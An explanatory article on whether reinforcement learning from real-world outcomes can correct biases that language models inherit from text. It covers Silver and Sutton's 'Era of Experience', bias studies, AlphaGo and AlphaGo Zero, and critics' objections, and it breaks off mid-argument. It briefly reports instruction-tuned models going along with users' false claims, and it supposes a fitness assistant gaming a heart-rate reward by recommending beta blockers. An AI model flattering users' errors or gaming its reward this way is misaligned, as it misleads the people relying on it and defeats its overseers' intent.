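# Can reinforcement learning from real-world feedback let AI systems move beyond the biases of their training data?

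## What language models inherit from text, and how feedback changes them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training AI systems by trial and error. A system tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Programs that learn this way have equalled or exceeded human play at backgammon, chess and Go. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead begin by learning to imitate a vast body of text, most of it written by people, and they absorb its mistakes and prejudices along with its knowledge.

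In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that an AI system could correct such errors if its reward depended on what happens in the world after it acts. Their proposal has drawn both support and objections. Judging it requires understanding what models learn from text and how rewards change that.

### Learning by prediction

A language model's training begins with pretraining. The model is given the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, which may be a word or part of one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the piece the writer used gets a higher probability next time. An enormous number of these adjustments produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text.

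Pretraining minimises the average of −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to a passage *x* from the training text. The term −log *p*(*x*) is zero when the model gives the passage a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best possible model on this measure is one whose probabilities match the distribution of the text exactly. The measure doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If seven in ten passages about cracking one's knuckles go on to mention arthritis, the ideal model gives arthritis a probability of 70%, whatever the medical facts are.

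Kalai and colleagues class biases learned from the training text as "garbage in, garbage out", and separate them from invented details, which come from gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Language models often favour the correct answer when their training text contains several answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether prediction filters out falsehood by itself. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and every wrong solution the error generator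 could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%.

With random errors, the largest of the four models in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59.0%, and the three smaller ones showed no preference for it. With errors that all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. (The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which accounts for most of the shortfall below 50%.) So the largest model could partly discount random errors, but a consistent false rule did as well as the truth. Krestnikov cannot explain one exception, in which the false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in each derivation and the correct solution got 55.6%. These models are also tiny, with at most 86 million parameters in the main experiment. Still, the result is a warning about popular misconceptions, which are much more like the consistent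 rule than like random errors.

### Three kinds of inherited bias

"Bias" can mean a false belief, a systematic error of judgement or a social prejudice. Evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

A model has a false belief, loosely speaking, when it asserts or accepts an untrue claim. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the classic study of such beliefs, tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. It introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the training text makes likely. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied with a remark about glass and light, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The largest models were generally the least truthful, presumably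 because they had learned the training text better.

Both those scores and the test itself are now out of date. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simple classifier could separate the test's right answers from its wrong ones with substantial accuracy using only six surface features. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also points to evidence of contamination, meaning that the test material has leaked into models' training data.

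In a more recent example, *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models* tested four models on claims from a rumour-debunking platform. All four rejected the claim that eating too much sugar causes diabetes and accepted the claim, marked false by experts, that water left over from washing rice can be used for beauty. Text also preserves retracted findings. *AI misuse of retracted literature* found that ChatGPT-4o based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted papers. This figure is only suggestive, because a chatbot can find such papers through a web search as well as learn them in training.

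*Cancer-Myth* tests models on 585 patient questions that each assume a cancer myth is true. None of the leading models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrected the myth more than 43% of the time. This result also needs careful interpretation, since a model may fail to correct a myth either because it holds the same false belief or because it goes along with the patient despite having the right information.

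Errors of judgement are harder to see in a single answer, because they appear in how the answer changes with something irrelevant. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 such errors by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one containing an irrelevant cue. In a test of anchoring, the neutral prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose, and the other version first asks whether the share will be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no systematic effect and a positive score means the model makes the error known from human psychology. After training to follow instructions, Google's T5 model scored 0.50 on one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs.

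In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a word-association test from psychology to measure social prejudice. They asked GPT-4 to put "white" or "black" next to each of sixteen words. It gave "white" to all eight pleasant words, such as "joyful", and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, such as "nasty". On a standard test of overt bias, the same model correctly replied that it had too little information on 98% of ambiguous questions. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, Bai and colleagues found biased associations on 19 of 21 stereotypes. All of those models except Alpaca-7B had already been trained with RL on human feedback.

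### How much comes from pretraining

None of these examples proves that pretraining caused the bias, because the models people use have also been through post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers, and continues with RL. Either step could remove a bias or add one.

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more for errors of judgement. They fine-tuned each of two base models, T5 and OLMo, on both models' instruction data. The resulting patterns of error grouped more closely by base model than by instruction data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, barely above the 0.014 for random groups. A second pair, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern.

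This is decent evidence that pretraining shapes the pattern, but 0.104 is a loose fit, and T5 and OLMo differ in architecture as well as in training text. Both models also scored near zero on the belief-bias test before fine-tuning. T5 then went from −0.03 to 0.50, and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. Any bias from pretraining therefore barely showed on this test until later training brought it out, in opposite directions for the two models.

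Other errors seem to come from post-training itself. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice flipped when the question was reworded. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced both tendencies to the fine-tuning. Post-training may also explain part of the silence about cancer myths. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* found that models trained to follow instructions accept a user's false claims significantly more often than base models do.

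Post-training can reduce some social biases and increase others. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had the base and post-trained versions of ten recent models choose between job applicants while varying the names and graduation dates. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 called back applicants with typically black names 7.1 percentage points less often than applicants with typically white ones, and post-training cut that gap to 0.2 points. But post-training lowered the callback rate for older applicants in eight of the ten models, by 3.6 points on average over all ten, and IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points. Results from intermediate versions of one model, Olmo 3, suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the stage responsible.

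The evidence on false beliefs is more encouraging. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But a model that stops repeating a myth because its trainers disapproved of it is still learning from people, through its trainers' judgment instead of human-written text. Silver and Sutton propose that models learn from real-world feedback instead.

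### Learning by reward

In RL the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer or action a probability. The policy receives a situation, such as a question, and draws an answer at random according to its own probabilities. Something scores the answer. The training algorithm then changes the parameters so that well-scored answers become more likely, and the loop starts again. The simplest version of that change, the basic policy-gradient update, is

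$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability the policy gives answer *y* in situation *x*. The gradient ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to raise the logarithm of that probability. The step size α is a small number, *r* is the reward, and *b* is a baseline, usually the average reward for that situation. The update raises the log-probability of the sampled answer if its reward is above the baseline and lowers it if the reward is below, in proportion to the difference.

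Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.2, which serves as the baseline. When the model produces the right answer, the update makes that answer more likely, with a weight of 0.8, and when it produces a wrong one, the update makes that answer less likely, with a weight of 0.2. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of the updates, but it makes individual updates less noisy.

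Pretraining fits the same formula, except that *y* is a passage somebody else wrote and the weight is always 1, so myths and facts are weighted equally. RL replaces that constant with a number that can be higher for facts than for myths, which is the whole basis for hoping that RL might correct what a model learned from text.

Developers seldom let the reward act alone. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The penalty keeps the model's language fluent and makes it harder for the model to wander off into odd answers that score well by accident. It also protects whatever the starting model had wrong. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances reward against drift is

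$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose that π₀ prefers a popular error to the truth by 1,000 to 1, and that the truth earns a reward of 1 and the error 0. With β at 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds for the truth by about 22,000, and the truth ends up ahead by 22 to 1. With β at 0.5 it multiplies them by only about 7, and the error keeps a lead of roughly 135 to 1, even after perfect training with a perfectly accurate reward.

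### Where the reward comes from

The update works the same way whatever produces the number *r*. In practice there are four main sources.

The most familiar kind of feedback is human judgement. People compare a model's answers, and developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences and score new answers in their place. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, because the rater scores an action before anyone knows its consequences. For example, an expert might approve a health plan without anyone following it to see what happens. They argue that a system rewarded this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

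A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, so it needs no rater. The check may compare an answer with a known solution, run a program against tests, or pass a proof to software that verifies each step. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more with the help of proof-checking software. Few questions outside mathematics and programming come with an automatic check, which limits where this kind of reward can be used.

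Silver and Sutton care most about measured outcomes. A health assistant could earn reward from changes in a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a climate project from the level of carbon dioxide in the air. They call such rewards grounded because the number depends on what happened after the action, not on anyone's opinion of it. One of their examples, the strength of a new material measured in a simulator, is less grounded than it looks because the simulator contains only the physics its programmers put there.

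The remaining source is user behaviour, which is partly opinion and partly measurement. Silver and Sutton count sales, visits and likes as grounded signals, and they would also count a user's report that a cake tasted good, because the user has eaten it. These signals record real events, but they also reflect people's beliefs and prejudices, which influence what they choose and enjoy.

### Text or world, prediction or reward

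Arguments about learning from experience often conflate two questions. The first is whether the information comes from people's text and opinions or from events in the world. The second is whether the system learns by predicting or by collecting reward. All four combinations exist or are easy to imagine.

| | Learns by prediction | Learns by reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Information from people's text and judgements** | Pretraining on text | RL against a reward model |
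| **Information from events in the world** | AI weather models | A health assistant rewarded for changes in heart rate |

(A proof checker fits neither row well. Nobody's opinion enters into its verdict, but it measures nothing outside mathematics.)

AI weather models show that a system can learn from real-world data without RL. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It takes no actions and receives no rewards. It had no weather folklore to unlearn, because its training data contained temperatures, pressures and winds rather than what people say about the weather. These records have their own faults, which come from instruments and from the physical models used to fill gaps between measurements.

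Silver and Sutton also rely on prediction. They suggest that an agent should build a world model, which forecasts the consequences of the agent's actions and corrects itself when a forecast is wrong. If such an agent abandoned a false belief, the cause might be the new data and the prediction errors more than the reward. But a system that acts can also run experiments that nobody has tried, whereas GraphCast predicts from weather records and cannot influence what they contain.

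## The case that experience can correct what text taught

Experiments that nobody has tried are central to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver and Sutton released it in April 2025 as a chapter for a forthcoming MIT Press book. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. They believe AI is leaving an "era of human data" and entering one in which systems learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

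Part of their case is that text good enough to improve a strong model is running out, and that no text contains a discovery nobody has made. The rest is about error, and it would apply even if the supply of text were endless.

### The echo chamber

Silver and Sutton imagine training an AI system on the thoughts and expert answers of past eras. It might have explained a physical problem by the spirits living in things 5,000 years ago, by the will of a god 1,000 years ago, by Newton's mechanics 300 years ago, and by quantum mechanics 50 years ago. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles when the results disagreed. Without that contact with the world, they conclude, even a very sophisticated system becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already believe.

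The sequence is a sketch that groups together rather different things. Newton's mechanics still gives the right answers for bridges and billiard balls, so a system trained on it would need experiments at very high speeds or atomic scales to detect its errors. This account of scientific progress also doesn't mention reward. Forming a hypothesis and revising it after a failed forecast is closer to learning by prediction than to learning from reward.

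Silver offered a simpler version in April 2026, in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. If a language model were released in a world where people believe that the Earth is flat, and it could not interact with the real world, Silver says it would remain a flat-earther even if it kept improving its own code. His remark about code is a criticism of the rest of the industry. According to WIRED, most AI companies plan to reach superintelligence through the coding and research abilities of language models. Better code might help a model extract more from the same books, but it would not give the model any new observations of the Earth.

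How convincing the thought experiment is depends on what the flat-earthers wrote down. If their books included sailors' reports of ships sinking below the horizon and travellers' notes on unfamiliar stars, a capable reader might work out the truth from the books alone. But Krestnikov's small models generally failed to favour the truth over a consistent false rule, which gives Silver some support. If every book gave the same false explanation for the ships, a model trained on those books might have little basis for rejecting it.

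Experience can correct a false belief only where the belief affects what happens. Over one kilometre, the Earth's surface curves about eight centimetres away from a flat plane, so an agent rewarded for building sound houses would lose no reward by assuming the Earth is flat. An agent rewarded for bringing ships across an ocean would keep missing its harbours if it made the same assumption.

### Tasting the cake

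Language models do get feedback after pretraining, but Silver and Sutton think most of it keeps them confined to existing human knowledge, because it is human prejudgement. They say that relying on it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. Ratings help at first, because the raters know a good deal. Eventually the model produces the best plans its raters can recognise, and any better plan that looks wrong to them gets a low score. The qualifier "usually" is needed because people can often recognise a good answer they could never have produced, as when a reader follows an ingenious proof.

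One of Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards, how a cake tastes to the person eating it, suggests how to get past that ceiling. An expert who only reads the recipe might reject it because of a strange ingredient, even though the person who eats the cake might love it.

Silver and Sutton's language-teaching example works the same way. The assistant could earn its reward from an expert who approves a lesson plan in advance, or from the student's exam results. The examiners' standards are still human, so an examiner who marks down a regional accent would teach the assistant to train students out of it. But those standards apply to what the student can now do. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this mix of human judgment and real results, noting that a dog learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience.

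### How users would steer the reward

One measurement makes a poor goal. An assistant rewarded only for lowering a user's resting heart rate might do well by recommending beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, to someone who wanted to get fit. Silver and Sutton accept that a single signal won't produce a general assistant that people can direct. They sketch a scheme with two levels, which would run roughly like this:

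1. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network called the reward function takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and turns them into a single number. For fitness, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
3. The agent gives advice, receives the number, and learns by RL to raise it.
4. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are. Training then adjusts the reward function, changing which signals it uses or how it combines them.
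5. The agent carries on learning under the revised reward.

Silver and Sutton describe the scheme only in words, but the standard way to write such a problem is

$$\max_{\phi}\; U\big(\theta^{*}(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^{*}(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta}\; R_{\phi}(\theta)$$

Here φ stands for the parameters of the reward function and θ for those of the policy. *R*<sub>φ</sub>(θ) is the reward that policy θ collects under reward function φ, and θ\*(φ) is the policy that collects the most. *U* is the satisfaction that users report when the agent follows θ\*(φ). The lower level, on the right, finds the best policy for a fixed reward function. The upper level searches for the reward function whose best policy leaves users most satisfied.

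Suppose the fitness assistant learns that long walks raise its reward, and the user gets a sore knee. The user's complaint would change the reward function to give less weight to steps and more to reports of pain. The user might complain once a month, while a watch records heart rate all day, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of learning from measurements.

Silver and Sutton also present the scheme as a safety measure. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns all the Earth's resources into them. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward before that happened, though they say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also concede that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. Critics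 have attacked the scheme itself, in which the final test is still human approval.

### The argument in full

Silver and Sutton don't set out numbered premises, and they leave some of what they need unsaid. Written out, the case that experience can correct inherited bias depends on six claims:

1. *Text passes on its errors.* A model trained only on human writing and human ratings has no reliable way to detect a mistake that both contain.
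2. *Errors have consequences.* Somewhere in what the agent does, acting on the mistake leads to a measurably worse result than acting without it.
3. *Reward changes beliefs.* Training on results makes the system's beliefs more accurate, beyond teaching it which actions pay.
4. *The agent tries the better option.* It takes actions that its training text made unlikely, and does so often enough to learn that they work.
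5. *The agent gets a fair sample of results.* What it observes is enough to judge the options it usually passes over.
6. *The reward measures the right thing.* The signals match what people want, or user feedback corrects them when they don't.

If all six conditions hold, an agent with grounded rewards should be able to test what it inherited and abandon what fails. But they may hold for one kind of bias and fail for another. Silver and Sutton's historical examples all concern false beliefs about the physical world, where errors are most likely to cause visible failures. Social prejudice fits these conditions less easily, because an employer with plenty of good applicants may lose nothing measurable by rejecting some because of their names.

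### AlphaGo with and without human games

The main precedent comes from Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The errors a program can inherit from human games are conventional but mistaken judgements about which moves are good. According to Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), the original AlphaGo's policy first learned to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. It then won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program. Next, the policy played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, learning from its wins and losses through the basic policy-gradient update. After this training, it won 85% of its games against Pachi.

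For its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. In the second game it played move 37, which commentators almost unanimously said no human would play. AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000, based on the policy trained on human moves. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. If experts had set its training reward by rating each move before seeing the result, they would probably have scored moves like that one badly.

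In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Its neural network looks at a position and produces two things, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to decide which lines to follow. The moves that the search visits most are usually much better than the network's first suggestions. The program plays one of them, finishes the game, and then trains the network to reduce

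$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a$$

where *z* is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), *v* is the result that the network predicted, *p<sub>a</sub>* is the probability it gave to move *a*, and *q<sub>a</sub>* is the probability that came out of the search. (The full formula has a third term, which keeps the parameters small.) The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

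The first part of this formula ties training to who won the game. The second part closely resembles the objective used in pretraining, except that the network learns to predict the move its own search selected instead of a person's next word. Those moves get better as the program improves.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The score overstates the effect of dropping the human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Silver and colleagues measured two of the design changes separately and found that each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

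In a more careful comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human moves, then tested how well both networks predicted moves in professional games. The imitator predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time, and the self-taught AlphaGo Zero 49.0%. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the imitator within its first 24 hours of training.

The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win those professional games. Its mean squared error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the imitator and 0.25 for always giving both sides an even chance. (These figures come from the manuscript's table of results, though one sentence in its text states the reverse.) The self-taught network was therefore worse at predicting experts' moves but better at predicting the results, as Silver and Sutton's argument would lead us to expect. The comparison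 isn't entirely even, because the imitator learned from amateur games and its training gave little weight to predicting winners.

Neither result reveals what happens when a system starts with human data and then learns from experience, which is the situation of a language model. The closest case is AlphaGo Master. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating human games and kept some features that its programmers had designed by hand. DeepMind rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds per move:

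| Program | Began from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | No | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network, without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master first learned from human games, but it went on to beat top professionals 60–0 online, so that start didn't confine it to human ability. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in a match with longer thinking times. Human habits might have held AlphaGo Master back a little, but its hand-designed features could also explain the gap.

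What AlphaGo Zero learned, and when, is also suggestive. It rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study, and later tended to play variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

### Why Go is a favourable case

AlphaGo Zero had advantages in Go that a health assistant or a climate project would lack. The most basic was that Silver and colleagues supplied the exact rules, so a simulated move led to the same position as it would on a real board. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of how much this helped, since the same network's rating falls by more than 2,000 points without search. An agent giving medical advice has no such simulator and must rely on a model of the body that may contain the same errors the agent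 is supposed to correct.

AlphaGo Zero also got results quickly, averaging about 19 games a second over the three days of its first run. Many of those games could be wasted without harm, so its designers mixed random noise into the search's starting preferences so that any legal move might be tried. A doctor cannot choose drugs that way. An assistant that waits three months to see whether its advice has changed someone's heart rate gets four results a year from each user. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about drug trials, which no AI system can complete overnight. They count this delay as a safety benefit because it may slow AI self-improvement, but it would also slow the correction of errors.

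The reward in Go is a win or a loss, and players agree on which is which, but the programmers still had to choose the scoring rules. Under the usual human rules, a game that stops before the players have settled their borders has no well-defined score. Silver and colleagues therefore trained the program with the stricter Tromp–Taylor rules. These can score any final position, but nobody has a comparable rule for deciding whether a person has become healthier.

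Later programs relaxed some of these conditions. MuZero, from 2020, learned Atari games without being given the rules. Outside games, Dean reports more modest gains of about 4% in video compression and in allocating memory on computer chips, and of 5% to 30% in areas such as chip layout and sorting routines when DeepMind tailored the method to the problem. Most of these tasks still have a fast simulator and a clear score. Silver and Sutton themselves say that this generation of RL systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones with many vague rewards. Human text gave AI systems their breadth, and supporters of learning from experience disagree about whether to keep using it.

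### Two ways to pursue the idea

One option is to apply RL to a language model that has already learned from text. In their essay, Silver and Sutton praise the Chinese company DeepSeek for rewarding a model's answers and letting it develop its own problem-solving strategies, and they say that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. By late 2026 this is the industry's mainstream approach, and its clearest successes are in mathematics, where software can check a proof. A model built this way starts RL with all the biases it inherited from text, so all six claims matter.

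The other option is to use no human data at all. Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue this at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. According to Fortune (2026), many considered him among the most dogmatic advocates of RL. He told WIRED that human data is "like a kind of fossil fuel", a shortcut that will run out. Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company will use no pretraining or human data of any kind.

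A system trained without human text would have no inherited bias to overcome. Having read neither that the Earth is flat nor that it is round, it would have to find everything out for itself. Sequoia Capital speaks of rediscovering language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. The system's mistakes would come from its rewards and its surroundings, so the choice of surroundings is important. *The Shape of the Ask*, rustj's commentary on the WIRED interview, lists simulated experience among the things Silver expects these systems to learn from. Simulations could reintroduce programmers' beliefs.

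The company has plenty of money to try. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired six senior people as "cofounders", four of them former colleagues of Silver's at DeepMind.

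In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, a start-up run by the programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In the announcement, quoted in Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), he wrote that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. His main complaint is that today's models stop learning once their training ends. An inherited false belief that did no harm during training can therefore persist after release, however often events contradict it. Oak Lab wants agents that keep learning for as long as they run.

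Sutton and Javed also distrust simulators. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, they defend a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore an approximation that it must keep updating, and they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". An agent that never stops learning faces catastrophic forgetting, in which new lessons overwrite old skills. Sutton thinks this is "totally curable" with a method he and Javed call continual backprop. Their goal is a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

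## Three arguments that experience will not be enough

Most critics of *Welcome to the Era of Experience* agree that AI systems should learn from results, but doubt that this will achieve as much as Silver and Sutton expect. Some think that text already provides part of what experience is supposed to provide. Others argue that reward can only select among ideas that something else has produced, or that people reintroduce human error when they choose what to reward.

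### Text already contains experience

Training data contains more than opinion. It includes ships' logs, reports of clinical trials and failed experiments, and disputes between people who interpret the same evidence differently. A model trained on it learns second-hand from human experience.

*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay that shares Silver and Sutton's general aim, adds that language can explain a result as well as report it. When a program fails its test, the reward is just a low number. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, no matter how long the program is or how much the mistake could teach. An error message, however, may show where the program failed, and a colleague may explain why and suggest a better rule. The essay also notes that an experiment that overturns a theory depends on equipment, mathematics and hypotheses that came from other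 people.

Silver and Sutton leave more room for language than this criticism suggests. In a footnote, they allow an agent to adapt "in-context", using what it has just read or observed without changing its parameters. A coding agent of the kind they describe could therefore read the error message. They object to relying on text that people wrote in the past, so the important question is how far such text can be used to correct its own mistakes.

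### Which errors averaging removes

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained only to imitate can outperform everyone it imitates. The researchers trained small language models to predict the next characters in records of online chess games, with a limit on the players' ratings. The models received no reward and were not given the rules. The model limited to players rated up to 1,000 and the one limited to players rated up to 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500.

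The trick lies in how a model picks its moves. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities from which it draws them. The usual formula is

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

where *p*(*y*) is the model's original probability for answer *y* and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. Close to zero, the model nearly always gives its single most likely answer, which amounts to taking a vote among the people it learned from.

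Zhang and colleagues proved that the vote is essential in their setting. Without it, a perfect imitator of equally represented players scores the average of their results, which can't exceed the best player's score. When the model takes a vote, players who saw a danger can outvote one who blundered. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in a few positions.

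Voting works only if people make different mistakes. Suppose that 40% of writers answer a question correctly. In one case the other 60% scatter evenly over four wrong answers, and in the other they all believe the same myth. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly would give the right answer this often:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different wrong answers, 15% each | 40% | 64% | 97% |
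| One shared wrong answer, 60% | 40% | 31% | 12% |

The procedure almost eliminates scattered errors but makes the shared error worse. Krestnikov's largest model showed a similar split between random and consistent errors during training.

The chess result was limited, since a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players choose more similar moves, leaving fewer scattered errors to remove, and their measurements of how varied the moves were fit that explanation. They warn that their result is "just denoising of errors" and provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

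### When the majority is wrong

A model can still favor the truth over a shared myth if the people who know better write more. In the example above, each of the 40% who know the truth would have to write more than one and a half times as much about the subject as each believer. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Lawyers write more about contracts than plumbers do, so a model that copies the frequencies of text about contracts will mostly copy lawyers.

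This may help explain why the four models tested on health rumours were right about sugar and diabetes but wrong about rice water. Doctors write a lot about diabetes, but few specialists have any reason to write about rice water.

Abreu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated writers describing a made-up world of people, places and jobs. With 100 writers who each got only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model learned more than 80% of the facts. In a second experiment, each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about those, and with enough writers the model came close to perfect. Abreu and colleagues offer this second result as an answer to shared misconceptions, but it is weaker than it looks because the simulation seems to have given each writer random errors instead of the same popular myth.

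Text can also contain a truth that none of its writers knew. One author might record who founded a company, and another where that person was born, without either knowing both facts. No simulated writer could then say where the company's founder was born. On questions like this, Abreu and colleagues' model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It scored over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Working out the shape of the Earth from one book of sailors' reports and another about the stars would require combining facts in a similar way.

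So text can correct scattered errors, errors that specialists argue against, and some errors that show up when a reader combines two sources. Feedback from the world would have to deal with the rest, including mistakes that nearly every writer shares and questions that depend on an observation nobody made or wrote down. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

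Silver considers the remainder the important part. In a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, reported by Physics World, he said that giving a system existing human knowledge doesn't answer "the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Results from board games support his view. The chess programs that imitated human players only reached a rating of around 1,500, which is ordinary for an amateur, whereas programs that learned from their own games surpassed every human player. A system that learns only from existing text also can't repeat an experiment with one thing changed.

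### Where new ideas come from

Reward can test an idea only after something has produced it. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who worked on AlphaProof, thinks today's language models cannot produce the kind of idea that transforms a science. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, builds his argument on three kinds of inference, which he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

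- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. Measles causes a rash and this child has measles, so the child will have a rash.
- *Induction* finds a rule from many cases. Every child with measles so far has had a rash, so measles probably causes rashes.
- *Abduction* guesses at an explanation. This child has a rash, so perhaps the child has measles. If no known rule explains the rash, the doctor may have to invent one.

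Zahavy says that AI is good at induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but he claims that language models are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap to new first principles.

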